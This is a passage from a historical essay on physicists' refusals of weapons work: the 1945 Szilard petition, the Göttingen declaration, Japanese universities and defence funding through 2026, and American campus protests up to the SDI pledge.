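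None of this restrained the United States. The physicists' silence was meant to keep the bomb from Germany, but it also helped the United States to build it first. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to withhold a paper predicting that neutrons could turn common uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that would also undergo fission. The American project made plutonium this way for the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. Szilard had worked with Albert Einstein to interest the American government in fission, because he wanted the United States to have atomic weapons before Germany did.

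### Opposition to using the bomb in 1945

By 1945 many of these physicists worked for the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. Its sites included the Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab) in Chicago, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Los Alamos in New Mexico. Universities and companies ran the laboratories, but General Leslie Groves of the US Army controlled the whole project. Germany's surrender in May ended the fear of a German bomb, which had led many of the physicists to join.

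On 2 June Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago research, briefed Met Lab staff on the findings of the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy. *The Manhattan Project*, an online history of the programme, describes a flurry of activity after the briefing. On 11 June a committee of seven, chaired by the physicist James Franck, completed a report for the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson.

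In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that other countries could build atomic bombs within a few years, so the United States could be safe only under an international agreement. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement required. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. If Japan still fought on, the United States might use the bomb with the approval of the United Nations and the American public. For readers who thought international control hopeless, they argued that an arms race would start as soon as the bomb was revealed, so the United States should delay even a demonstration and use the time to extend its lead.

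The government already had advice from more senior scientists. The Interim Committee had recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning. *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) recounts that the committee's scientific panel (Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos) rejected the Franck Report and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The panel's *Science Panel’s Report to the Interim Committee* (1945) did recommend telling Russia, France and China about the progress of the work before the bomb was used.

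Franck went to Washington to deliver the report, but one of Stimson's aides falsely told him that Stimson was away. Compton attached a note objecting that the report overlooked the lives that using the bomb might save. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report. Military censors inked out one sentence of it and softened others.

Szilard then began a petition to President Truman. His first version, which he described in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in the current phase of the war. It gained 59 signatures, and he rewrote it to attract more. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms.

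Accounts differ on how many people signed Szilard's petition. The list of names attached to the final version has 70 entries, including Szilard. Gronlund (2023), in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, counts Szilard and 68 others, and a note on another copy gives 68 signers. The list is the best evidence, so 70 is probably right for the final Chicago version. Some larger totals include people who signed other drafts or signed at Oak Ridge.

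A secret poll at the Met Lab gives a broader picture of opinion. Daniels (1945) reported in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* that 150 people voted, about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections polled. He dated the vote "Thursday, July 18", but 18 July was a Wednesday, so the vote probably took place on Thursday 12 July.

| Preferred course | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most militarily effective way | 23 | 15% |
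| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

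The poll result can support opposite conclusions. About 72 per cent wanted a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender before full use. But the most popular answer did not define a "military demonstration in Japan", and an official could have counted it as support for an attack. Only 13 per cent opposed any military use in the war.

### How the army contained the petition

Szilard had already tried to reach Truman through James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, who refused to pass on his memorandum. Groves then insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who sent it to Groves through his deputy, Kenneth Nichols. Groves held it until August before sending it to Stimson's office. Stimson was still in Europe with Truman, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, and an assistant filed the petition as secret without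 either man seeing it.

The army also made it hard to gather signatures at other sites. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard urged colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos to take a moral stand, reminding them that people condemned Germans for failing to protest against the Nazis. Gest, who signed the petition at Oak Ridge, recalls in the memoir *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* that scientists there had already held meetings on the political implications of atomic energy. The physicist Eugene Wigner took the petition to Oak Ridge, where it spread quickly until military authorities stopped it, arguing that it endangered security by implying that a usable bomb existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate it.

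Groves's policy of compartmentalisation, which gave workers only the information they needed for their jobs, had made organising difficult from the start. Many employees did not know that they were helping to build a bomb. Even within the Met Lab, the physicist John Simpson did not know what Franck and Szilard were doing, as he recalled in CERN Courier. Workers could not easily learn what colleagues at other sites thought, and Groves, whose plans the petition opposed, controlled its route to the president.

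Truman might not have changed his decision even if the petition had reached him. The army tested the first bomb on 16 July, the day before the date on the petition's final version, so the scientists could no longer prevent the bomb's completion by stopping work, and they had not threatened to stop. Gronlund names Joseph Rotblat, a physicist from Britain, as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. He left in late 1944, once he had concluded that Germany was not building a bomb, and the work continued without him. Gronlund incorrectly places his departure after Germany's defeat.

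Many signers had little protection against reprisals. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition from the National Archives, found lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. Dannen infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that few signers continued in weapons work; some could not get security clearance, and others objected to making nuclear weapons.

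### The campaign against the May-Johnson bill

After the war the government needed a law to decide who would run atomic research and production. The War Department drafted what became the May-Johnson bill, which would have created a commission with sweeping powers over atomic energy. Truman urged Congress on 3 October 1945 to pass it quickly. *The Manhattan Project* records that Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. Many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge objected. Critics feared that the army would dominate the commission and that secrecy rules would stifle research.

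*A peril and a hope* (Smith, 1965) describes how scientists organised at the project's sites and then formed a national federation, the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. Its members warned that the United States could not keep a monopoly on the bomb, that no effective defence existed, and that an arms race would probably destroy civilisation. They campaigned for international control of atomic energy and for a better domestic law.

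The scientists wrote to members of Congress, testified, spoke to newspapers and demanded longer hearings. The Chicago group enlisted Edward Levi, a law professor, to criticise the bill's treatment of research. Anderson, who had withheld his thesis in 1940, also spoke out. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the public generally supported the scientists. Civic organisations, including groups of veterans and farmers, joined the campaign. Congress received telegrams during the fight, as recalled by a newspaper quoted in a 1949 newsletter of the federation, FAS.

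In 1945, TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that a flood of protests had led the House Military Affairs Committee to begin overhauling the bill. Some scientists talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown. Support for the bill declined, and Truman withdrew his backing. Senator Brien McMahon, who had secured the creation of a special Senate committee on atomic energy and become its chairman, held daily hearings and introduced a substitute bill on 20 December. Groves opposed it for its weak security provisions, its limited role for the military and its civilian custody of atomic weapons.

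### What civilians gained

Truman signed McMahon's amended bill on 1 August 1946. The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) created the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five civilian members took over the army's laboratories, factories and bomb production.

Senator Arthur Vandenberg had secured an amendment that returned some influence to the armed forces. It created a Military Liaison Committee, which the commission had to consult on military uses of atomic energy. If the committee objected to a decision, it could take the dispute to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, who could appeal to the president. The House wanted to go further and put a military representative on the commission itself. Vandenberg and other senators resisted. TIME reported that the House backed down in the final negotiations.

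The scientists won less on secrecy. FAS's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* explains that Congress kept the Manhattan Project's rigid controls on information about atomic bombs. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a short history of the law, notes that McMahon's first draft reflected the scientists' views but that later changes blocked some of their goals. Civilian custody of the weapons was also incomplete, since the president could order the commission to hand bombs to the armed forces. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield* records a break in civilian custody during the Korean War. The campaign changed the terms on which the military's work continued, but it did not reduce the number of bombs or achieve the international control that the scientists wanted.

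### Why did lobbying succeed when the petition had failed?

The support of eminent scientists does not explain the difference. In June 1945 Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer advised using the bomb, and the government followed their advice. In October the same three accepted the May-Johnson bill, but it failed.

Secrecy is a better explanation. After Hiroshima the scientists could discuss the bomb's existence with the public, Congress and colleagues at other sites. Groves could no longer block their message by holding on to a document, because they could approach any member of Congress or any newspaper. They also had about ten months, compared with the few weeks between the Franck Report and Hiroshima. Their request was also easier to grant, because they were asking Congress to choose who would manage the bomb in peacetime, rather than asking a president to hold back a new weapon during a war,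 as they had in the petition.

But Congress might have chosen civilian control even without the scientists. Senators had their own reasons to resist a powerful agency designed by the War Department. A majority of them wanted an all-civilian commission, and *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an encyclopedia article, reports that the Senate passed the bill unanimously. The rival May-Johnson bill also provided for civilian commissioners, so the two sides were arguing about how much influence the military would have.

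But Congress was not united, as the House's attempt to add a military commissioner shows. In October 1945 the president, the War Department and leading scientific administrators all supported a bill that Congress might have passed within weeks. After the protests, the House committee revised the bill, Truman changed his mind and McMahon proposed an alternative. This order of events fits the finding by Amenta and colleagues that movements have most influence over what legislators consider. It does not prove that the protests changed Truman's mind, and the senators' own preferences explain the final vote at least as well. The scientists' most likely contribution was to prevent a quick vote, which gave senators who already favoured civilian control time to write a different law.

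## Why did refusals by physicists in West Germany and Japan last for decades?

In 1950 Japanese scientists promised to do no research for war. Eighteen West German physicists made a narrower promise in 1957, when they told their government that they would not help it to make nuclear weapons. West Germany never built a bomb, and Japanese universities largely kept out of their own country's military research until the 2020s. But for much of that time neither refusal faced a serious test, because no West German government ever asked the physicists to build a bomb, and Japan's defence ministry did not begin to offer universities research money regularly until 2015.

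### How the physicists came to refuse

In the Paris treaties of October 1954, West Germany promised its allies not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. It could still have obtained them from an ally or helped to make them in another country. Franz Josef Strauss, who became defence minister in October 1956, wanted a smaller army with battlefield nuclear weapons. Kollert (2000) argues that Strauss and Chancellor Konrad Adenauer also wanted West Germany to be able to produce nuclear weapons.

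Several leading physicists sat on a government working group on nuclear physics, and evening conversations with Strauss had alarmed them. In November 1956 they wrote privately to two ministers that none of them would work on nuclear weapons, and that they would speak out if the government planned to buy or make any. Strauss met them in January, berated them and threatened them with the law on treason. He also assured them that the government did not want nuclear weapons under purely national control. Some of the group then thought they had done enough.

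The West German physicists changed their minds after Chancellor Konrad Adenauer told reporters on 5 April 1957 that tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, were merely a development of artillery and that West German forces must have them too. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a physicist at the Max Planck Institute for Physics in Göttingen, drafted a public reply, and the chemist Otto Hahn gave it to the press on 12 April.

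The signers worked at several universities and research institutes. Four of them (Hahn, Max Born, Werner Heisenberg and Max von Laue) had won Nobel prizes. Hahn and another signer, Fritz Strassmann, had done the experiments that revealed fission, and several of the eighteen had worked on Germany's wartime uranium research.

Bopp, Born and colleagues (1957), in the *Göttingen Declaration*, refused to take any part in producing, testing or using atomic weapons, but promised to keep working on peaceful atomic energy. They also corrected Adenauer, explaining that a tactical weapon was as destructive as an ordinary atomic bomb. They recommended that West Germany voluntarily give up all nuclear weapons, but they offered the great powers no advice and accepted that fear of the hydrogen bomb was helping to keep the peace for the time being. The Spectator's *Adenauer and the Gottingen Veto* (1957)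 praised this restraint but understated the refusal by calling it a "hint".

### What the government conceded

Adenauer replied that whether a small country should renounce nuclear weapons was a matter of foreign and military policy and had nothing to do with scientific knowledge. Strauss added that the physicists were not responsible for defending Europe against a Soviet attack. This was a reasonable objection to their political advice, but it did not apply to their refusal to work on nuclear weapons themselves, because refusing required no expertise in strategy.

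With an election due in September, Adenauer wanted to end the quarrel quickly. On 17 April he met five of the signers, and the two sides issued a joint statement. The government said it would still not produce nuclear weapons, so it had no reason to ask the physicists to help develop them. This gave the physicists a public assurance, but it only repeated a promise the government had made in 1954.

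Adenauer's party and its Bavarian ally won just over half the vote. On 25 March 1958 the Bundestag, the West German parliament, resolved to equip the armed forces with "the most modern weapons", which in practice meant weapons able to carry nuclear warheads. The United States agreed in May 1959 to train German personnel to use them, and by 1963 German units had short-range rockets designed for nuclear warheads. The Americans kept control of the warheads, and neither country could use them without the other's consent.

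The physicists therefore failed to keep nuclear weapons out of the army's plans. The United States was a substitute supplier, in the sense used earlier for refused contracts, so West German forces could prepare for nuclear war without any German physicist working on a warhead.

### Did the declaration keep West Germany from building a bomb?

In *Physik und Verantwortung* (2007), a press release for the fiftieth anniversary of the Göttingen declaration, the German Physical Society maintained that the debate the declaration started contributed substantially to the government abandoning its plans for nuclear weapons and to Germany not becoming a nuclear-armed state.

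Opposition from its allies would probably have kept West Germany from building a national bomb even without the physicists' declaration of April 1957. After the declaration, West Germany went on negotiating with France and Italy over joint production of nuclear weapons, and the talks became official late that year. They ended because Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power in France in 1958, stopped them. The United States did not want an independent German bomb either. By the time West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, its allies' opposition had long made one impractical.

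The declaration could have mattered more if de Gaulle had let the joint project continue. The 1954 promise covered production on West German territory, so it would not have stopped German physicists from working on a bomb in France, but the eighteen had ruled out taking part anywhere. West Germany would have had to send younger or less experienced people, which might have caused delay and embarrassment. Because the project ended, nobody can say how many of the eighteen would have kept their word or how much their absence would have hurt the project.

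Historians also disagree about why the physicists signed. Lorenz (2011), in *Protest of the physicists*, argues that they had many motives, including moral responsibility and the interests of nuclear research, and that they gained prominence from the affair. Lorenz still credits them with stimulating public debate and forcing the government to respond. Kraus, who interviewed surviving signers for her own history, objects that Lorenz based his book on secondary literature and says little that is accurate about the events.

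The eighteen agreed on little beyond the refusal. Weizsäcker tried to organise further joint statements in 1958 and 1961 but failed both times. Born supported the 1958 mass campaign against nuclear armament, while Hahn kept away from it because of its links to the Social Democrats. But nearly the same group founded the Federation of German Scientists (VDW) in 1959, as Kollert records. The federation's statement on nuclear weapons, climate change and energy (VDW, 2024) again endorsed the declaration's words about scientists' responsibility, seventeen years after Weizsäcker, the last of the eighteen, had died. The federation can repeat their position, but it does not employ the physicists a bomb programme would need.

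### Japan turns a vow into rules

Japanese scientists set out to prevent a repetition of their own wartime work. That work included poison gas, biological weapons, human experiments and research on atomic bombs, according to Kimoto, a historian of science. The Science Council of Japan, which the state set up in 1949 to represent the country's researchers, vowed in 1950 never to engage in research for war. In 1967 it made a similar vow about research for "military purposes", after news that the American military had helped to pay for a Physical Society of Japan conference (Japan Times, 2017).

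The Physical Society went further in September 1967, when its members resolved to accept no support from any armed forces, Japanese or foreign, and to have no other cooperation with them. Since 1995 the society has applied the resolution only to research that is plainly military. This meant it did not have to judge physicists by their employer or source of money when their research had no evident military purpose.

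Unlike the council and the society, a university could stop a professor from taking military money, because researchers normally need their institution's approval to apply for outside funds. Shinshu University, for example, did not let its staff apply for defence ministry funds because the military might use their results. In 2018 Hokkaido University gave up the rest of a defence grant for research on reducing drag on ships, citing the council's position. Such rules bind researchers who disagree with them and those who join the university later. They also spare a junior researcher from refusing a senior colleague's project alone.

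### The defence ministry's research fund

Japan's defence ministry launched the National Security Technology Research Promotion Fund in 2015 to pay for basic research with possible military uses. The Japan Times reported in March 2017 that the fund's budget had risen from ¥300 million that first year to ¥600 million in 2016 and ¥11 billion in 2017.

The Science Council of Japan responded that month with its *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017), which affirmed the two earlier vows. The council objected that the fund chose projects for their usefulness to future defence equipment, and that ministry officials, not outside experts, oversaw the research. It asked universities to review whether proposals were technically and ethically appropriate, and asked learned societies to write guidelines. It did not tell universities to refuse all defence money.

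The ministry's rules address some of these criticisms. Nishiyama (2021) lists them in *Academic Research for Defense*: researchers may publish freely, the ministry gives them no secrets and does not classify their results, and its programme officers do not intervene in the research. These rules limit what the ministry can do during a project, but they do not change why it chose the project.

The council's claim to speak for scientists was also questionable. According to Pacific Sentinel's *Science Council of Japan passes draft statement rejecting military research* (2017), the committee that drafted the statement wanted to let all members vote on it, but the executive board adopted it without that vote. Some board members feared that a debate would throw the general assembly into chaos.

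The table shows the number of applications to the fund in selected years. The university figures for 2024 and 2025 are approximate.

| Fiscal year | All applications | From universities |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 109 | 58 |
| 2016 | 44 | 23 |
| 2017 | 104 | 22 |
| 2018 | 73 | 12 |
| 2024 | 203 | 40 |
| 2025 | 340 | 120 |
| 2026 | 560 | 291 |

The fall in university applications began a year before the council's statement, so the statement cannot explain all of it. Between 2016 and 2017, the budget grew eighteenfold and applications from companies and public research institutes rose from 21 to 82, but universities submitted one fewer. Something other than a lack of money was holding universities back. The statement probably contributed, along with the older vows and the universities' own rules.

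### Why universities returned

By 2026 much of this restraint had gone. 俄羅斯衛星通訊社's *日本“軍事研究”資助應徵數激增* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of a report by Japan's Kyodo news agency, puts that year's budget at about ¥12.9 billion. The ministry chose 47 projects, of which universities led 30, public institutes 11, and companies and others 6. Eleven universities won funding for the first time, including Osaka, Keio and Nagoya. J-CAST ニュース's *小泉進次郎防衛相、防衛研究への大学応募急増を歓迎 「姿勢は明らかに変わってきた」* (2026) reports that the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, said academia's attitude to defence had clearly changed.

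Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities ‘cautiously commit’ to defence research* (2026) attributes the change to financial pressure as well as shifting attitudes. State grants to national universities have shrunk since 2004, when the government turned them into separate corporations. An editorial in the regional newspaper 信濃毎日新聞, *〈社説〉大学と軍事研究 学問の府の責務手放すな* (2026), compares the cuts to starving the universities into submission. It reports that Shinshu University lifted its ban in November 2025 and won three projects the following year, including one on storing hydrogen and methane at normal pressure.

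The ministry also made its offer more attractive. It added grants for researchers' own projects in 2025 and opened the fund to medical research in 2026, according to 环球杂志's *日本这盘棋，下得有点大* (2026), a critical article in a Chinese magazine. Medicine and medical engineering immediately became the largest field, with 11 of the 47 projects.

Nagoya University took part even though it has had a Peace Charter since 1987. The ministry chose one of its projects, on next-generation communications, in 2026. At a protest covered in *日本民间团体集会 反对大学研究用于军事目的* (央视新闻, Chinese state television, 2026), the emeritus professor Junosuke Yasukawa argued that the charter could not prevent the university from returning to military work because its drafters never faced up to the university's own part in the war.

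### Pressure on the Science Council

In 2020 the prime minister, Yoshihide Suga, refused to appoint six of the council's nominees, although earlier prime ministers had generally treated such appointments as a formality. In June 2025 parliament passed a law that turned the council from a state body into a special corporation, although the council had asked for fundamental changes to the bill. The Communist Party's newspaper, しんぶん赤旗, covered the change in *学術会議が法人に/新会長「学術の独立性守る」* (2026). The new body began work on 1 October 2026 with 229 members. The six nominees' terms had expired the day before, and they had never taken their seats. The new president, Kazuto Kato, said they were still owed a convincing explanation.

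The regional newspaper's editorial traces this pressure to the council's 2017 statement. That is plausible, but Suga did not give the statement as the reason, and all six nominees worked in the humanities, law or social sciences. The law's effect on the council's independence is also mixed. The prime minister no longer appoints its members, but does appoint the auditors who inspect its work. The law also cannot have started the rise in university applications, which was already under way in 2024.

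Japan's government now wants universities to do more than basic research. In July 2026 the cabinet adopted a policy of building up defence research facilities at universities and national institutes. The Communist newspaper しんぶん赤旗 attacked the policy in *主張/大学に軍事研究所/学術研究の土台破壊する暴挙* (2026). In November it reported in *武器開発研究 大学に委託/軍事研究所設置も狙う 防衛省の下請け機関化* (2026) that the defence ministry plans to commission weapons research from universities starting in the 2027 fiscal year. That plan still needs money in next year's budget.

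### Irreplaceable people and lasting rules

The Göttingen physicists could refuse without anyone's permission, and their government could not overrule them by changing a university's policy. Their power came from their scarcity, which was bound to decline because, as professors, they were training the people who could replace them. Unless those students also refused, the government could wait and recruit them instead.

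Japanese universities made refusal the normal practice for each new generation, but a university's rule against military work lasts only while its administrators keep it. Shinshu University's leaders reversed theirs by letting willing researchers apply, and did not have to persuade every researcher to do military work.

Universities compete with one another, so one that refuses defence money while its rivals accept it may lose equipment, junior staff and later grants. Each university that joins the fund makes joining look more normal to the rest. The council could recommend a common policy but could not enforce one or replace the income that a refusing university lost. The refusal would have had a more lasting effect if every university had adopted rules to support it and had secure civilian funding. The council requested such funding in 2017.

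### Objections to the Japanese refusal

One objection is that the universities merely left defence research to others. Japanese companies built tanks, warships and aircraft throughout the period, and in 2017 nearly four-fifths of applications to the fund came from companies and public institutes. If the vows were meant to limit Japan's armed forces, others did much of the work that the universities refused. Supporters can reply that the vows were also meant to keep universities open and independent, and could do so even while companies made weapons. The ministry's efforts to attract universities also suggest that companies could not supply everything it wanted.

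Another objection is that a ban on defence money can stop dual-use research, which has both civilian and military applications. Civilians may lose the benefits of work on hydrogen storage or medical devices, and researchers who want to do that work are less free to do so. The council came to accept part of this argument. In July 2022 its president, Takaaki Kajita, told the government that it was no longer realistic to separate research by whether it might have a military use.

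Critics of the fund say that the source of the money still matters. The Chinese magazine points out that the ministry can steer research through the topics it pays for, even if it never interferes in a project, and that since 2020 a separate programme has moved promising results towards equipment development. Reviewing each proposal, as the council recommended in 2017, would let a university accept some dual-use work and refuse the rest, but it also leaves the decision to administrators who need the money. Shinshu has disclosed little about how it reviewed the three projects it approved.

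## What did American researchers' refusals achieve, from Vietnam to Star Wars?

During the Vietnam War, protesters at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford pressed their universities to give up military research, as many Japanese universities did. In 1985 thousands of American scientists personally promised, as the Göttingen physicists had, to take no money for President Reagan's missile defence programme.

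### The research stoppage of 4 March 1969

In 1967 MIT held $94.9 million in Defense Department contracts, nearly half of it for classified work. In December 1968, 50 senior professors there, including the heads of biology, chemistry and physics, signed a statement that became the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Founding Document* (1968). They warned that the misuse of science threatened humanity's existence, and that the government's actions in Vietnam had shaken their confidence in its judgement.

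Professors and students at MIT planned a protest for 4 March 1969 but disagreed about its form. According to Inside Higher Ed, some found the word "strike" too confrontational, so the professors settled on a one-day research stoppage with meetings about science and the war. They also persuaded the administration to endorse a day of reflection, which made the stoppage less of a threat, according to the history website Bunk. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Ignores Protest at M.I.T* reported that few Harvard researchers seemed likely to join. A one-day stoppage with the employer's approval can hardly have hindered the military. But the professors' group, the Union of Concerned Scientists, survived and campaigned against Reagan's Star Wars programme sixteen years later.

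The protesters mainly targeted Sentinel, a planned system for shooting down nuclear missiles. Computer specialists also opposed it. Daniel McCracken, who wrote programming textbooks, discussed the system's computers in the magazine Computers and Automation that July. He and his allies doubted that anyone could rely on software that nobody could test in a real attack. President Nixon had revised the plan on 14 March, but the Federation of American Scientists (1969) opposed the new version too.

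In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited anti-missile systems. Science for the People's *Science and the Military*, a 1988 magazine issue critical of military research, quotes Representative George Brown as saying that scientists' opposition led to the treaty. Their opposition probably made limits easier to defend in Washington, but it does not explain why the Soviet government agreed to them.

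### Stanford's military research moves down the road

The protests at Stanford had more measurable results. *The Cold War and American Science* (Leslie, 1993) describes two centres of military work there. The Stanford Electronics Laboratories did classified research on campus. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a nonprofit the university set up in 1946, did contract research a couple of miles away, including studies of chemical weapons and counterinsurgency in Thailand. In 1969 SRI held $28.7 million in military contracts and the university held $16.4 million.

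In April 1969 students occupied one of the electronics laboratories for nine days to demand an end to classified research at both institutions. The dean of engineering announced that the school would take no more classified contracts, and on 24 April the academic senate adopted rules that effectively ended classified research on campus. The Electronics Laboratories held about $2 million in contracts that broke the new rules.

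The protesters did less well with SRI. Some wanted Stanford to keep control of it and convert it to other work, while a majority of the university's study committee wanted to sell it with a ban on the most objectionable research. In May the trustees voted to part with it without restrictions. Most of the pressure had come from students and professors, and a poll of SRI's employees found little support for limits on contracts. But dissent there carried risks. Science for the People reports that SRI dismissed a researcher who had defended student antiwar protests at a staff meeting.

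By autumn one of the campus laboratories had closed. Twenty-five of its staff left for SRI, taking $800,000 in contracts with them, and six others went into business for themselves. This is a clear case of displacement, because the same people carried on the work at another organisation. The contracts they took were worth about two-fifths as much as all the contracts that broke the new rules. Similarly, half a century later, other contractors took over the Project Maven work that Google gave up.

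MIT also gave up its Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems. Charles Stark Draper, who ran it, challenged MIT's new policy on war research and then retired as director, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (1969). In 1970 MIT announced that it would separate from the laboratory, which took Draper's name, but MIT kept its other large military laboratory, Lincoln. The Draper laboratory became an independent nonprofit corporation in 1973 and continued to do military work. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (1992), which ran Reagan's missile defence programme, featured it in a report on technology that might have other uses.

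Military funding for universities fell nationwide for a time. Robert Krinsky calculated in Science for the People that Defense Department funding for academic research, adjusted for inflation, fell by 22 per cent between 1969 and 1970, and by 1975 was 48 per cent below its 1969 level. Krinsky attributes the fall to campus opposition, but Congress also passed a law in 1970 that limited the department to research with a specific military purpose. The figures cover only universities, so they do not show how much of the work moved to companies and independent institutes. President Carter's administration later interpreted the law loosely and raised spending. By 1986 universities were receiving more military research money than in any other year since 1960.

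### How Star Wars recruited academics

In March 1983 Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The result was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme that critics nicknamed Star Wars. It investigated whether lasers, particle beams and interceptors, with the sensors and computers to direct them, could stop a Soviet missile attack. The administration planned to spend $26 billion on it over five years.

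SDI's Innovative Science and Technology office was responsible for involving universities and small businesses. It received 3 per cent of the programme's budget, according to Physics Today's *Ionson and Mense Leave SDIO* (1988). In March 1985 its director, the astrophysicist James Ionson, briefed 240 academics from 124 institutions on the research he wanted. The office soon received about 3,000 inquiries.

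Ionson hoped for political benefits as well as research. Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* reports that MIT's president, Paul Gray, complained that Ionson had told researchers their participation would add "prestige and credibility" and encourage Congress to spend more. Gray said MIT would not be used in this way. In 1988 Ionson told Charles, in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*, that it was "absolute garbage" to suggest he had founded the office partly to win campus support.

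The presidents of MIT, Stanford and the California Institute of Technology also objected when Ionson claimed that their universities had joined SDI research groups. The members were in fact individual researchers or semi-independent centres, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and SRI. SRI was still doing military research sixteen years after Stanford's trustees had voted to part with the institute.

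### What the pledge bound people to do

In May 1985 two young researchers at Cornell, David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund, began a campaign against accepting SDI money. John Kogut and Michael Weissman, physicists at the University of Illinois, started another, and the organisers later combined their petitions.

*The Strategic Defense Initiative* (Thomsen, 2018) reproduces the final text of the pledge. Signers stated that no system could reliably protect the American population, and that a weaker one would speed up the arms race and endanger existing treaties. They expected SDI money to bring secrecy into universities. They also argued that researchers who took the money would lend their institution's name to the programme, whatever they thought of it. They promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds".

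The promise was narrow, since signers could still take money from the rest of the Pentagon, and nobody could penalise them for breaking it. It took effect for each signer at once, however few others signed. It was also easy to interpret, because signers only had to check where a grant came from. People who signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons, by contrast, had to decide what counted as supporting such weapons.

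Some 2,300 physicists signed the pledge within weeks, and by October it had reached more than 40 campuses (The Harvard Crimson, *A Commendable Stand*, 1985). At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physics faculty had signed (Physics Today), as had 42 of 56 at Princeton (The Press, *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*, 1985). Eight computer scientists at Berkeley made a similar promise in their own petition, *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985* (Thompson, Lawler and colleagues, 1985).

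Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed by 13 May 1986. They included majorities in 59 physics research departments, as the organisers defined them. Growth then nearly stopped, and the American total was only a little over 7,000 in late 1987. Weissman thought people tended to burn out and were hard to replace once the campaign seemed to have reached its goal.

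### Did SDI run short of researchers?

The pledge received more than twice as many signatures as Ionson's office received inquiries. This comparison makes the pledge look more effective than it was, because the office did not need most scientists. In the 1988 fiscal year it had $108 million, enough for about 550 contracts employing some 2,200 scientists, engineers and graduate students. About half of the contracts were at universities. The office could therefore fill its programme even if fewer than one in five of the original inquiries led to a contract.

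SDI payments to universities also rose sharply after the pledge began, from $24 million in 1985 to $133.4 million in 1986, in 1982 dollars. They fell to $101.3 million in 1987. The pledge may have contributed to the fall, since the total SDI budget was still growing, but universities still received four times as much as in 1985. Even at Cornell, the head of electrical engineering estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of the faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts. One Cornell engineer, J. R. Shealy, used SDI money for research on growing semiconductor crystals.

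The boycott might still have deprived SDI of the best people. Science for the People reports that 57 per cent of the faculty in the twenty highest-rated physics departments had signed. Ionson had originally wanted the country's "most brilliant minds", but later argued that two second-rate scientists were as good as a first-rate one. An SDI spokesman said in October 1987 that the boycott had had "absolutely no impact". Simon Worden, an assistant to the programme's director, said that very little SDI research was basic research. If so, the programme depended less on university physicists than on engineers, few of whom had signed. These officials had an obvious interest in playing down the boycott. The spending figures support them on the number of researchers, but don't show how good those researchers were.

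Some signers gave up no funding by making the promise. A discussion of research ethics in the American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public* includes the question of whether it is misleading to give up money one never intended to seek, with the example of a graduate student already supported by a civilian grant. Others expected to lose funding by signing. An assistant professor at Princeton told reporters that the military was "where the money is these days", because other research funds were getting tight.

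Some officials wanted to penalise scientists for opposing SDI. In 1985 Colonel Paul Theuer, who directed an army laboratory at the University of Illinois, ordered it to stop working with scientists who had publicly opposed the programme. He withdrew the order after heavy criticism. In 1986 Donald Hicks, who was in charge of Pentagon research contracts, said that professors could speak freely but he did not have to fund them. The Pentagon replied that he had been speaking hypothetically. Neither threat became policy, but researchers who needed military grants knew about both.

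The campus dispute produced one concession. Ionson announced that SDI work on university campuses would be unclassified and free of publication restrictions. This addressed one of the signers' complaints, although they still feared that the government would classify any project that succeeded. Cornell separately told researchers that their proposals to SDI must state that the university did not allow classified research, and that sponsors could not use its name in publicity.

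### Did the boycott violate academic freedom?

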